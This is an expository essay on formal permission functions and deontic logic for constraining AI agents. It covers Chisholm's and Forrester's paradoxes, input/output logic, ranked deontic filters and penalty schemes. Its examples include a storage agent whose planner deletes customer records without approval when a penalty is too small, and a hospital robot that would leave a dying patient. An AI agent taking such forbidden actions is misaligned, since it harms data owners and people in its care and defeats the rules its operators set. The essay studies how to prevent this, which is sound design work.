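Sometimes a program has no good basis for either verdict. Two rules of equal priority may conflict, or a calculation may be unfinished when the agent has to act. Some of the context may also be unavailable. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) concerns tool calls that break a policy because of facts the agent can't see. A third value, "undetermined", would record these cases.

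Jilk argues that two classes are still enough when the aim is to guarantee good behaviour. Histories that are neutral, mixed or unknown can be put in the good class or the bad class according to some criterion. Under a permissive criterion, the good class might include anything desirable or neutral, while under a restrictive one it might include only what is unambiguously desirable. This works because the agent must eventually either perform the action or not.

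The third value, "undetermined", is useful while a program is still gathering facts. If deleting the records is impermissible because the data officer has refused, checking the records again won't help. If it is undetermined because the approval register is offline, the agent should wait or try again. In Lavi's scheme, the system can defer or escalate a decision that fails the check, or request information. If the program runs out of time, it can convert "undetermined" to "impermissible".

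*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* has four outcomes: allow, deny, modify and approve. "Approve" means that the action still needs someone's approval. Each outcome can also come with obligations. For example, the system might allow a deletion on condition that the agent logs it. Two values, permissible and impermissible, can express most of this if the action space is detailed enough to treat deleting a file with a log and deleting it without one as separate actions. Only the first is then permissible. The richer outcomes save the planner from finding the acceptable version by trial and error.

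### Degrees of compliance

A two-valued function treats all violations alike. Exceeding a speed limit by 1 km/h gets the same verdict as exceeding it by 80. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, use degrees instead. Each norm i has a function φᵢ, which is zero or positive when the agent satisfies the norm and negative when it violates it. The size of a negative value measures how serious the violation is. They then define the total deviation as

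Ψ = Σᵢ αᵢ max(0, −φᵢ)

where αᵢ is the weight of norm i. If all the weights are above zero, Ψ is zero exactly when the action satisfies every norm, so the two-valued verdict is easy to recover: an action is permissible if and only if Ψ = 0.

They also define a "conscience score", Γ = Σᵢ αᵢφᵢ, which is less suitable for this purpose. Suppose an action satisfies one norm with φ₁ = 10 and violates another with φ₂ = −2, and both weights are 1. Then Γ is 8, a positive score, even though the action breaks a rule. Ψ is 2, because the surplus on the first norm doesn't cancel the violation of the second.

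Lavi makes the same point with an AI system that suspends user accounts. The system adds up signals such as automated flags, similarity to known abuse and the model's confidence, and suspends an account when the total reaches a threshold. The total can reach the threshold even if nobody has checked whether, say, a compromised device caused the suspicious activity. Lavi claims to prove that a weighted score is never equivalent to a list of conditions that must all hold, but the two are equivalent if each condition is worth one point and the threshold equals the number of conditions. Lavi might reply that this is no longer a true scoring system, and the warning does hold whenever an action can reach the threshold while failing a required condition.

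Using degrees to correct actions is riskier than using them to describe violations. The correcting component in Batzorig and colleagues takes the action u₀ that the planner proposes and replaces it with the action u that minimises

‖u − u₀‖² + ηΨ(u)

The first term keeps the new action close to the original, and η sets how strongly violations count. Suppose a norm with weight 1 limits the storage agent to transferring 100 MB per second, and the planner proposes 130. With η = 20, the minimum is at 120, which still breaks the limit. The component reduces the speed to 100 only if η is at least 60. A strict filter would never allow more than 100, whatever the planner proposed.

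Their simulation shows a similar pattern. Four agents moved towards random goals in a shared space, with a norm that required them to stay a minimum distance apart. Without correction, they were too close in 18.7% of time steps. The fullest version of the method reduced this to 2.4%, while the task completion rate fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. That is a large improvement, but it isn't enough for an agent that may never break the norm. The method also needs a measure of distance between actions. This makes sense for speeds and positions, but it's unclear how far "delete the records" is from "ask the administrator".

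Degrees are most useful at a dead end, where no action is permissible, because they can show which violation is least bad. A programmer could have the agent use the two-valued verdict whenever at least one action is permissible, and choose the action with the smallest Ψ only at a dead end. The agent would then never accept a worse violation in exchange for usefulness.

The designer of such a scale must also decide what the numbers mean. Kaptein and colleagues' functions are supposed to return the probability of a violation, but their example policy on sending data outside the company returns the sensitivity of the data the agent has accessed divided by the maximum sensitivity. On a five-point scale, data at level 3 gives 0.6. That number measures how serious the disclosure would be, not how likely it is to break a rule.

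### The agent's purpose

None of the four arguments explicitly records why the agent acts. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, objects that current systems in machine ethics evaluate only actions, and so can't distinguish reducing pollution out of duty from reducing it for public relations. Olson's alternative comes from Immanuel Kant's Formula of the Universal Law, which tells people to act only on a *maxim* that they can at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim has the form "I will do this action for this purpose", and permission applies to the two together:

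Perm(For(action, purpose))

Suppose Karli wants money to travel, and considers getting it by falsely promising to repay her friend Jan. To test her maxim, we first generalise it, so that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. We then suppose that Karli wills this world and also wills to act on her own maxim in it. Nobody in that world believes promises to repay, so a false promise wouldn't get her any money. But her maxim requires that it would, and this contradiction makes the maxim impermissible.

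To show why purpose matters, Olson compares a person who uses a knife to kill a rival for a job with a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save the patient's life. But the patient has also consented, and c can already contain that fact. The two ways of reducing pollution differ only in purpose, but both are presumably permissible, and the purpose affects how much credit the agent deserves.

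A better test is a pair of actions that differ only in purpose but get different verdicts. Suppose the company allows software to open customer records only for maintenance. It is permissible for the storage agent to open a folder of records at 20:00 to look for duplicate files, but impermissible for it to open the same folder at the same time to compile a list of customers for a salesperson. The function therefore needs purpose as an argument.

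The purpose can be written into the context or given its own argument. The choice is only a matter of notation, because if p is the purpose, Perm_R(a, t, (c, p), g) contains the same information as a function with five arguments. *ApplE* (2025), a formal vocabulary for ethical decisions, includes the agent's role and moral intention in its description of a context, along with the time and place. The policy function in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* has a separate argument for intent.

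The purpose is harder to determine. The time and the data officer's approval come from records outside the agent, but the purpose may come from the planner, which the permission function is supposed to constrain. If the storage agent can open any folder by entering "maintenance", the rule gives little protection. The company could instead forbid the storage agent from sending customer lists to anyone, which is easier to check because it concerns a later action.

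Olson discusses the opposite move, adding context to a maxim, but avoids it for now because people could tailor their maxims to get the verdict they want. For example, Karli could narrow hers to making false promises on one particular rainy Tuesday. If everyone made false promises only on that day, people would probably still believe most promises, and the maxim might pass. Ordinary rules don't have this weakness, because a rule against opening records for sales purposes applies on rainy Tuesdays too, unless somebody has written an exception.

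Writing the purpose into c only partly answers the Kantian objection, because the purpose has no effect unless R contains a rule about it, and someone has to anticipate which purposes matter. Olson's method needs no such rules, since its verdicts follow from one principle and facts about the world. But it permits a maxim whenever the agent can't derive a contradiction, so an agent that knows less may permit more. An agent that didn't know that people stop believing promises when others break them would permit Karli's false promise. Olson adds a default that makes a maxim impermissible if the agent can't prove it permissible, but this doesn't help here, because by Olson's definition a maxim with no derivable contradiction already counts as provably permissible.

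## Deontic logic and its paradoxes

The procedure in the previous section compares each candidate action with one rule at a time. *Deontic logic*, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, also covers what follows from several rules together. McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction* credits Georg Henrik von Wright with effectively founding the field in a 1951 paper. He held that "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden" are related to one another just as "necessary", "possible" and "impossible" are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this analogy back at least to tenth-century Islamic writers.

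### Standard deontic logic

The best-known system is *standard deontic logic*, which adds three operators to ordinary logic. If p is a sentence such as "the agent deletes temporary files", then Op means that p is obligatory, Pp that it is permissible and Fp that it is forbidden. Any one is enough to define the other two.

| Meaning | In terms of O | In terms of P | In terms of F |
|---|---|---|---|
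| p is obligatory | Op | ¬P¬p | F¬p |
| p is permissible | ¬O¬p | Pp | ¬Fp |
| p is forbidden | O¬p | ¬Pp | Fp |

Pp means only that p isn't forbidden, which is called weak permission. By these definitions every p is either forbidden or permissible, but a rule set may not determine which, so a program that has to return a verdict needs a closure rule for the cases the rules leave open.

The system keeps the truths of ordinary logic and the rule that q follows from p and p → q. It adds two axioms and one more rule.

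- **Axiom K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that q holds whenever p does, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory too.
- **Axiom D:** Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- **Necessitation:** if p is a theorem, which means that logic alone proves it, then Op is also a theorem.

Necessitation has the strange result that it is obligatory for the server to be either on or off. Von Wright rejected it, and most logicians who keep it do so for mathematical convenience. The system has no axiom Op → p, because people and machines can break rules.

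The meaning of the operators comes from *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things could be. Each world w has a set of *ideal worlds*, in which everything is as the rules of w require. Then, in w,

- Op is true if p holds in every ideal world,
- Pp is true if p holds in at least one ideal world, and
- Fp is true if p holds in no ideal world.

Suppose the storage agent must back up the mail server at 23:00, must not delete customer records, and may either keep or delete temporary files. These three choices give eight possible worlds. The agent makes the backup and keeps the records in only two of them, so these are the ideal worlds. It deletes the temporary files in one and keeps them in the other, so both options are permissible.

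Axiom D is true because every world must have at least one ideal world. If Op and O¬p were both true, p would be both true and false in that ideal world.

### What the logic adds to a yes-or-no function

Deontic logic provides a way to derive a permission function's verdict on an action from the rules. The function itself only has to return the verdict. Suppose the company also requires the storage agent to pause the search indexer if the agent backs up the mail server. Let b be "the agent makes the backup" and s be "the agent pauses the indexer".

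| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ob | rule |
| 2 | O(b → s) | rule |
| 3 | Ob → Os | line 2 and axiom K |
| 4 | Os | lines 1 and 3 |

Running the indexer at 23:00 is therefore forbidden, although neither rule alone forbids it. The rule about backups doesn't mention the indexer, and the rule about the indexer allows it to run when no backup is running. A program that checked the rules separately, before the backup had begun, would let the indexer run.

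The logic also gives a test for inconsistency. If another department requires the indexer to run at 23:00, the rules imply both Os and O¬s, which contradicts axiom D. A list of simple obligations Op₁, …, Opₙ is consistent if there is a situation in which p₁, …, pₙ are all true. If the list also includes permissions, each permission Pq needs a situation in which q and p₁, …, pₙ are all true. A company could run this test before it switches the agent on.

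The test finds only logical contradictions. Two jobs that each need the whole processor at 23:00 would pass, because their descriptions don't contradict each other. To find this conflict, a program needs the fact that the jobs can't run together and the principle that an agent can only be obliged to do what is possible.

The rules that let deontic logic derive new obligations also produce its paradoxes. Two of the three below depend on a rule called *inheritance*, which makes every logical consequence of an obligation obligatory. Inheritance holds because, if p → q is a theorem, then O(p → q) is a theorem by necessitation, and Op → Oq follows by axiom K.

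### Ross's paradox and free choice

In 1941 Alf Ross pointed out that an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it. "The letter is mailed" implies "the letter is mailed or burned", so inheritance makes the second obligatory if the first is.

The same is true of permissions. Let t be "the agent deletes temporary files" and r be "the agent deletes customer records". The symbol ∨ means "or".

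| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pt | the rules allow it |
| 2 | ¬(t ∨ r) → ¬t | ordinary logic |
| 3 | O¬(t ∨ r) → O¬t | line 2 and inheritance |
| 4 | ¬O¬t → ¬O¬(t ∨ r) | line 3, reversed |
| 5 | P(t ∨ r) | lines 1 and 4, and the definition of P |

Line 5 means only that some ideal world contains one of the two deletions, which is true. But in ordinary English, a permission to do one thing or another usually offers a choice. Shi (2024), in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, gives the example of a child who may eat an apple or a banana, and who may therefore eat either. Logicians call this *free choice permission*:

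P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq)

If a programmer added this principle to standard deontic logic, line 5 would imply Pr, and the storage agent would be permitted to delete the customer records. Since r could stand for any action, a machine that reasoned this way would permit every action once it permitted one.

Some philosophers think there is no real paradox. Castañeda attributed the oddity to how people talk, since nobody who knew that John ought to mail the letter would say merely that he ought to mail or burn it. This is a good defence of the logic, in which burning the letter stays forbidden, but it is less reassuring for a system whose components exchange sentences. If a program reports that the agent "may delete temporary files or customer records", a planner built on a language model may well interpret this as permission to choose either. A monitor that counted fulfilled obligations would also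 credit the agent for burning the letter, because burning it satisfies "mail or burn". A permission function avoids both errors if it evaluates only single candidate actions and never passes on a verdict about an "or" statement.

It is also possible to define a permission that really does offer a choice. Shi reports a definition that Johan van Benthem gave in 1979, in which d means "all the demands of the rules are met" and □ means "necessarily":

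P*p = □(p → d)

On this definition, p is permitted if every way of doing p satisfies the rules. P\*(t ∨ r) then implies both P\*t and P\*r, while P\*t doesn't imply P\*(t ∨ r), so free choice holds and Ross's inference fails. However, P\*t also implies P\*(t ∧ r), which permits deleting the temporary files and the customer records together. The definition avoids granting this permission only because P\*t is false if the agent could delete the records at the same time. Hardly any action is permitted in this sense unless its description also rules out everything forbidden that the agent might do along with it.

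### Chisholm's four sentences

Roderick Chisholm's 1963 paradox is about what an agent should do after breaking a rule. It consists of four sentences about a man called Jones. Let g be "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t be "Jones tells them that he is coming".

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Og | Jones ought to go |
| 2 | O(g → t) | It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them |
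| 3 | ¬g → O¬t | If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them |
| 4 | ¬g | He doesn't go |
| 5 | Ot | lines 1 and 2, and axiom K |
| 6 | O¬t | lines 3 and 4 |
| 7 | ¬O¬t | line 5 and axiom D |

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, although the four sentences seem consistent. Line 3 is a *contrary-to-duty rule*, a rule about what to do once another rule has been broken.

A company could easily give the storage agent these three rules: it must back up the mail server; if it does, it must tell the administrator that the mail is safe; and if it doesn't, it must not say so. If the agent then makes no backup, any administrator would know what the rules require, but a machine using standard deontic logic would derive both that the agent must send the message and that it must not. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the machine could also prove that deleting the customer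 records is permissible.

Rewriting the sentences doesn't help. If line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from line 1 and adds nothing. O(¬g → t) also follows from line 1, so the machine would derive opposite instructions about what to do after the violation. If line 2 becomes g → Ot, it follows from line 4, because Jones doesn't go.

Giving up axiom D removes the contradiction, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* lists several reasons why this isn't a good solution. The machine would still derive both Ot and O¬t, and from these it would derive every other obligation. For any q, t → (¬t → q) is a theorem, so Ot implies O(¬t → q) by inheritance, which together with O¬t implies Oq by axiom K. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) calls this result "deontic explosion".

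Most logicians have instead looked for a better way to write "if". They write "if p, then q is obligatory" as O(q | p), a single unit that doesn't break down into an "if" and an O. There are two ways to get from such a rule to an unconditional obligation.

- **Factual detachment:** from O(q | p) and p, infer Oq.
- **Deontic detachment:** from O(q | p) and Op, infer Oq.

In Chisholm's case, factual detachment gives O¬t and deontic detachment gives Ot, so a logic that accepts both rules without restriction still derives conflicting obligations.

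Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969 that O(q | p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. For the storage agent, the best worlds contain a backup and a message. Among the worlds without a backup, those without a message are best. All the company's rules are true on this ranking, and no contradiction follows. But factual detachment fails, so the agent can't combine the rule for a missing backup with the fact that the backup is missing to conclude that it must not send a message.

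A common compromise allows factual detachment only once p is settled, meaning that nobody can change it. This works well for the storage agent, because once the time for the backup has passed, the missing backup is settled and the agent has to stay silent. It works less well for Jones, who has to decide whether to tell his neighbours while he could still go. Carmo and Jones therefore count a fact as settled if the agent has decided on it. They distinguish what is ideally obligatory from what is actually obligatory given the agent's decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which of the two obligations should guide action.

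Treating decisions as settled facts poses a more practical danger for a machine, because its planner could make a new duty apply simply by deciding to break an old one.

### The gentle murder

James Forrester's paradox, from 1984, makes that danger vivid. Let k be "Smith kills his mother" and m be "Smith kills his mother gently".

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O¬k | Smith ought not to kill his mother |
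| 2 | k → Om | If he kills her, he ought to kill her gently |
| 3 | k | He kills her |
| 4 | Om | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | m → k | Killing gently is killing |
| 6 | Om → Ok | line 5 and inheritance |
| 7 | Ok | lines 4 and 6 |
| 8 | ¬O¬k | line 7 and axiom D |

Line 8 contradicts line 1, but line 7 is a problem even without that contradiction, because the logic lets us derive that Smith ought to kill his mother from the fact that he kills her.

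Data protection rules can have the same form. Suppose the storage agent must not delete customer records without approval, but if it does, it must delete them securely, so that nobody can recover them. If the planner has put an unapproved deletion in its plan and the program treats the plan as a fact, the program will derive an obligation to delete the records securely, and therefore an obligation to delete them. The filter could then require the action it was meant to prevent. The obvious precaution is to exclude planned actions from the facts the filter uses, at least while the agent can still change its plan.

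Solutions based on time don't help with Forrester's paradox, because killing and killing gently happen at the same moment. Another proposal, which builds on Castañeda's work, is that line 2 makes only the gentleness obligatory and leaves the killing outside the scope of O. The company could likewise require that any deletion be secure without requiring a "secure deletion". This works only if the formal language can describe the manner of an action separately from the action, which plain sentence letters such as m and k can't do.

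### Operators on actions

The operators of standard deontic logic apply to sentences, which can describe things other than actions, whereas a permission function classifies only actions. Von Wright's 1951 system also applied the operators to actions, but this alone doesn't solve the paradoxes. Ross's inference from "mailing the letter is obligatory" to "mailing or burning the letter is obligatory" is still valid if "mailing or burning" counts as an action that mailing implies.

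In *Permissions and Obligations* (1983), McCarty designed a language for describing actions, of the kind used in artificial intelligence, and used it to define permission and obligation. He claimed to show that the familiar paradoxes don't arise in his system.

John-Jules Meyer's dynamic deontic logic, from 1988, borrows from a logic of computer programs. There, [α]p means that p is true after every possible way of carrying out action α. Meyer added a sentence V, "a violation has occurred", an idea he took from the logician Alan Ross Anderson. If −α means not doing α, the definitions are

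- α is forbidden: [α]V
- α is obligatory: [−α]V
- α is permitted, in the weak sense: ¬[α]V

The weak sense of permission is dangerously lenient when an action can turn out in several ways. It permits an action that leads to a violation in nine outcomes out of ten, because the tenth contains no violation. A stronger definition, which is safer for a filter, permits α only if [α]OK is true, meaning that the sentence OK, "no violation has occurred", holds in every possible outcome of α.

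The stronger definition also deals with free choice. If α ∪ β means "do α or β", then [α ∪ β]OK is true exactly when [α]OK and [β]OK are both true. Permission to delete temporary files therefore doesn't imply permission to delete "temporary files or customer records", and anyone with the second permission may delete either. Ross's original puzzle about obligation remains. If every way of not mailing the letter leads to a violation, then so does neither mailing nor burning it, because that is one way of not mailing it. An obligation to mail the letter therefore still implies an obligation to mail or burn it.

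Chisholm's rules cause no contradiction if the obligations arise at different moments. For the storage agent, [b][−t]V means "after a backup, failing to send the message is a violation", and [−b][t]V means "after skipping the backup, sending the message is a violation". The two duties hold in different states, and the agent can be in only one of them. This solution is harder to apply to Jones, because he has to tell his neighbours before he goes.

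Like the do-no-harm principle, these definitions depend only on the final state, so they can miss a violation that the agent later undoes. Later logics, beginning with van der Meyden's in 1996, have *process norms*, which also cover the states along the way.

### Ensuring and admitting

Standard deontic logic also leaves out who has to act. Philosophers fill this gap with an operator for "the agent sees to it that p", written here as [agent]p. If r is "someone deletes the customer records", a ban on deletion can then mean either of two things:

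- O¬[agent]r: the agent must not delete the records.
- O[agent]¬r: the agent must see to it that nobody deletes them.

The agent can easily keep the first duty by doing nothing, but the second may require it to lock the records or block its colleagues. A company that wrote O¬r would not have specified which duty it meant.

John Horty argued in 2001 that "the agent ought to do this" differs in meaning from "it ought to be that the agent does this". Suppose someone with $5 can gamble, and will then either win another $5 or lose what he has. If worlds with more money are better, the best worlds are those in which he gambles and wins, so it ought to be that he gambles. But it doesn't follow that he ought to gamble, since he may lose everything. Horty's solution is to compare the available actions by all the outcomes each might have, and to base obligations on the actions that come out best. A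 machine that instead copied the agent's behaviour in the ideal world would gamble regardless of the risk.

Shi builds on this work and asks how much an action has to guarantee. An action *ensures* an outcome if the outcome happens no matter what everyone else does, and *admits* an outcome if the outcome remains possible.

In Shi's example, a new factory will dump a pollutant into a river. Another factory upstream can dump up to 60 grams a day, and more than 100 grams a day in total will kill the fish. Dumping 20 grams would ensure that the fish survive, while dumping 60 would only admit their survival, because they would live only if the other factory dumped no more than 40. The city permits the new factory to dump any amount "as long as the fish is not killed". The limit is 100 grams if this permission covers every amount that admits survival, but 40 if it covers only amounts that ensure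 it.

A permission can also mean that at least one permitted action has the result, which makes four kinds in all.

| | Ensures the outcome | Admits the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Every such action is permitted | limit of 40 grams | limit of 100 grams |
| Some such action is permitted | true if a contract requires at least 30 grams | true if a contract requires at least 50 grams |

With the 30-gram contract, the factory is permitted to dump 35 grams, which keeps the fish safe. With the 50-gram contract, no permitted amount ensures that the fish survive, but some permitted amounts make it possible.

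Shi proves that none of the four permissions can be defined from the other three when there are several agents. The distinction also deals with Ross's paradox. The inference from "p" to "p or q" is valid for the permissions in the bottom row, which only mean that some suitable action is permitted, but not for those in the top row, which cover every action of a given kind. A programmer who has to choose an operator for each rule can't switch between these meanings without noticing.

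The storage agent faces the same choice when it moves customer records to the scratch disk. If other programs can wipe the disk, the move leaves it possible for the records to survive but doesn't guarantee it. People who write rules for shared systems should specify whether an action must guarantee the required outcome or only leave it possible.

Shi's model has two relevant limits. It requires every agent to have at least one permitted action in every state, so it rules out dead ends by assumption. It also evaluates actions only one step at a time. Shi leaves to later work cases where one choice affects what is permitted afterward, such as a child who may eat one ice cream a day. "Seeing to it" also doesn't help with Chisholm's paradox by itself, because the obligation operator still obeys axioms K and D.

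### Jørgensen's dilemma and input/output logic

All these logics treat "the records must be kept" as a sentence that can be true or false. Many philosophers have denied that norms are either, because an order such as "Keep the records!" doesn't describe anything. But logic is usually understood as the study of how the truth of some sentences guarantees the truth of others. *Jørgensen's dilemma* is that there can be no logic of norms if norms have no truth value, yet some norms clearly follow from others. For example, anyone who has orders to keep all customer records, and knows that folder 7 contains some, can work out that folder 7 must be kept.

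The usual reply distinguishes a norm from a statement about norms. An official can create a permission by saying "You may park here for one hour." A passer-by who says the same words is reporting that a permission exists, and that report is true or false. Carlos Alchourrón argued that only the logic of such reports can rest on truth. He and others also held that conflicting obligations are inconsistent as norms, whereas a report that a company has issued conflicting rules can be true.

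This reply suits permission functions well. Perm_R reports whether an action is permissible according to R, and that report is true or false whatever one thinks about the rules themselves. But the reply is incomplete, because the program still has to derive the report from the rules. The distinction between norms and reports doesn't determine, for example, whether R requires p and q together if it requires p and requires q.

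David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre's *input/output logic*, from 2000, answers it by treating norms as instructions for turning facts into obligations. A norm is a pair (a, x), which means "if a, then x is obligatory", and neither the pair nor any part of the method requires norms to be true. In the simplest version, if N is the set of norms and A is the set of facts,

out(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A)))

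Cn stands for all the logical consequences of a set. The program first draws every consequence of the facts, then collects the x from each norm whose a is among them, and finally draws every consequence of the collected x's.

Take the storage agent's version of Chisholm's paradox, with ⊤ for a condition that is always met:

N = {(⊤, b), (b, t), (¬b, ¬t)} and A = {¬b}

The first norm always applies, so its output is b. The second doesn't apply, because the backup is obligatory but isn't a fact. The third applies, and its output is ¬t. The program therefore concludes, without contradiction, that the agent should have made the backup and must not say that the mail is safe. Input/output logic requires the designer to choose explicitly whether outputs can serve as new inputs. If they can, b triggers the second norm and the contradiction returns.

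This result is still flawed, because if b and ¬t are both obligatory, so is b ∧ ¬t, which requires the agent to make the backup and not report it. McNamara and Prakken describe the same "pragmatic oddity" in Chisholm's example, where Jones ought to go to his neighbours and also tell them that he isn't coming. A designer can remove the oddity by discarding any norm whose output contradicts the facts. Here the backup is no longer possible, which leaves only ¬t to guide the agent.

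Forrester's paradox needs this extra step too. Without it, the outputs would be "don't kill" and "kill gently", which contradict each other. The step leaves only "kill gently", but that still implies "kill", which is tolerable if the killing is already a fact and intolerable if it is only planned. The simplest version also still allows Ross's inference, because the last step draws every consequence of the output.

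Because the method treats an obligation only as an output, it is unclear how to express statements that combine norms with other concepts, such as "the agent believes that the backup is obligatory". A company whose rules mention what agents know or believe would need another logic alongside this method.

### Defeasible rules

In ordinary logic a conclusion never has to be withdrawn when new information arrives. Norms aren't like that. McNamara and Prakken give the example of a diner who ought to pass the salt shaker to anyone who asks for it, but not if he knows that it contains a deadly poison. *Defeasible deontic logic* allows for such cases by letting one rule defeat another. In a typical version, the program derives an obligation from a rule if

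1. the conditions of the rule are met, and
2. every rule that supports the opposite conclusion either doesn't apply or loses to a stronger rule that does.

Defeasible logic suits conflicts in which one duty is plainly more important. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch when her child starts choking. In standard deontic logic, she has two duties that she cannot both fulfil, whereas in a defeasible logic the duty to the child defeats the promise. The priorities and dates in the previous section resolved conflicts in a similar way.

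Donald Nute applied the idea to Chisholm's paradox by making deontic detachment defeasible. Without evidence that Jones isn't going, his duty to go implies a duty to tell the neighbours he is coming. Such evidence defeats the inference, leaving only the duty not to tell them. Unlike the solution based on settled facts, this one can apply before it is too late for him to go. But someone has to decide what counts as evidence, and a machine's own plan to break a rule should probably not count.

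Defeasible rules create a new risk that a program will treat a contrary-to-duty rule as an exception. Hatschka and colleagues illustrate the difference with a set of rules for holiday cottages. A cottage must have no fence. If it has one, the fence must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, it may have a fence. The rule about the sea is a true exception, so an owner who relies on it has done nothing wrong. An inland owner with a white fence has followed the second rule but has still broken the first.

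If a programmer encoded the colour rule as an exception, the program would permit white fences everywhere. The same mistake would be more serious on the company's server, where "If the agent deletes customer records without approval, it must report this at once" would become "the agent may delete customer records without approval as long as it reports this at once". To avoid this, the program has to keep the original prohibition in force after the agent has broken it, and also apply the reporting rule.

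## Keeping the rules apart from the planner

Deontic logic derives what a rule set requires, but an agent also needs a procedure for acting on the result. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a simple two-stage procedure, a "deontic filter" followed by the planner.

### Ranked principles and the deontic filter

In this scheme, a *principle* is a function that takes the state of the world and returns the options it permits. A principle "has grip" in a state if it rules out at least one option there. Each principle has a rank, and several principles can share a rank.

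The filter takes three steps.

1. It finds every principle that has grip in the current state.
2. It keeps only the highest-ranked of these.
3. It permits the options that all the remaining principles permit.

The planner then calculates the expected utility of each permitted option, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It chooses the option with the highest expected utility and breaks ties at random.

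Baum and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital robot that looks after up to three patients in separate rooms. The robot uses one unit of energy per unit of distance, and once it starts to recharge, it can't stop until the battery is full. Patients send it requests that range from fetching water to resuscitation. The robot's only options are to answer a request or recharge.

| State | Permitted options |
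|---|---|
| The request has high priority | answer |
| The request has low priority, and the robot has too little energy to serve it and then reach the charger | recharge |
| Any other state | answer, recharge |

The planner has a real choice only in the last row.

Suppose the robot is in room 1 with a patient who needs resuscitation. It has enough energy to help, but not to reach the charger afterwards. A saved life is worth 100, and recharging now would let the robot handle an average of 1.5 later emergencies that it would otherwise miss. Recharging is therefore worth 150 and helping the patient is worth 100, so a planner without the filter would recharge and leave the patient to die. The filter prevents this because it permits only helping the patient.

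Some people would prefer the robot to save more lives overall. Baum and colleagues reply that at least some ethicists would want it to stay, and that people wouldn't trust a robot they had seen turn away from a dying patient.

The second step of the filter has a flaw that doesn't show up in an example with two options. Suppose the storage agent uses this filter, and Rule 1 (no deleting customer records without approval) ranks above Rule 2 (no altering files between 09:00 and 17:00). At 11:00, without approval, both rules apply. The filter drops Rule 2 because it ranks lower, and then permits everything that Rule 1 permits, including compressing archives. But the two rules don't conflict, since the agent could obey both by asking the administrator. A better filter would apply the rules in order of rank, skipping any that would remove every remaining option, so that rank would matter only when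 rules conflict.

### When the principles permit nothing

A single principle always permits something in this scheme, because Baum and colleagues build each principle from an ordering of the options and permit whatever is at the top. But principles of equal rank can together permit nothing. Suppose the hospital adds a principle that the robot must never run out of power away from its charger, and ranks it equally with the one about high-priority requests. If an urgent request arrives when the battery is low, one principle permits only answering and the other only recharging, so the planner receives an empty set.

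A true moral dilemma, as philosophers use the term, is a situation in which no option is permissible. Baum and colleagues say that if the robot must never stop operating, its designers should choose equally ranked principles that always have at least one permitted option in common. They leave open what the robot should do if the designers fail to do so.

They also mention a more permissive filter, which allows any option that at least one of the top-ranked principles permits. In the hospital dilemma, this filter leaves the planner both options. But it is too lenient when the principles don't conflict. If the storage agent's two rules have equal rank, it permits compressing archives at 11:00, because Rule 1 permits it. It is therefore suitable only as a fallback when the stricter filter leaves no options.

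The forum post *Deontology and Tool AI* proposes a similar procedure for an agent that chooses between whole policies. The agent discards every policy that breaks a commandment and maximises utility among the rest. If no policy is left, it cancels the task and reports an error. This is sensible for office software, but the hospital robot can't abandon its task in an emergency.

The post also suggests that if at least one policy would move a human further from harm, the agent must discard every policy that makes no difference to humans. Like utilitarianism used as a rule set, a rule that permits only the safest policy leaves the planner little to decide. Taken literally, the suggested rule would also have a robot drag someone standing 100 feet from the edge of a subway platform one foot further away. A commenter expected people to end up in "a rubber-padded prison of some sort", even with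 the post's proposal to ignore very small probabilities of harm.

### Filters and penalties

Instead of filtering out forbidden actions, a programmer could subtract a penalty from their scores and let the planner maximise the total. Suppose the storage agent's score is the number of gigabytes it frees. It is 20:00 and the data officer hasn't approved anything, so deleting the customer records is forbidden.

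| Method | Best permitted action | Deleting the records | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | compress, 60 | removed | compress |
| Penalty of 50 | compress, 60 | 120 − 50 = 70 | delete the records |
| Penalty of 70 | compress, 60 | 120 − 70 = 50 | compress |
| Penalty of 70, records fill 500 GB | compress, 60 | 500 − 70 = 430 | delete the records |
| Penalty of 70, archives already compressed | delete temporary files, 40 | 120 − 70 = 50 | delete the records |

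The penalty protects the records only if

penalty > score of the best forbidden action − score of the best permitted action

Here the difference is 60 at first and rises to 440 when the records fill 500 GB. It also rises to 80 if the archives are already compressed, even though the records and the rule haven't changed. The programmer would have to predict both how valuable the forbidden action could become and how poor the alternatives could get.

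For a single choice, a large enough penalty works as well as a filter if the programmer can set a limit on the possible gains. For example, if the disk holds 1,000 GB, no action can free more than that, so a penalty of 1,001 always makes a forbidden action worse than doing nothing. Baum and colleagues suggest that no assignment of utilities could make their robot behave properly in every case. This seems too strong, because a world state can include the fact that the robot turned away from a patient it could have saved. If the number of later patients it could help is limited, a large enough penalty on such states would keep it in the room.

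Penalties have advantages too. Like degrees of compliance, they give the planner an answer even at a dead end. They also suit rules that only set a price. If a cloud provider charges extra for storage above a quota, the company may want its agent to exceed the quota whenever the space is worth the money.

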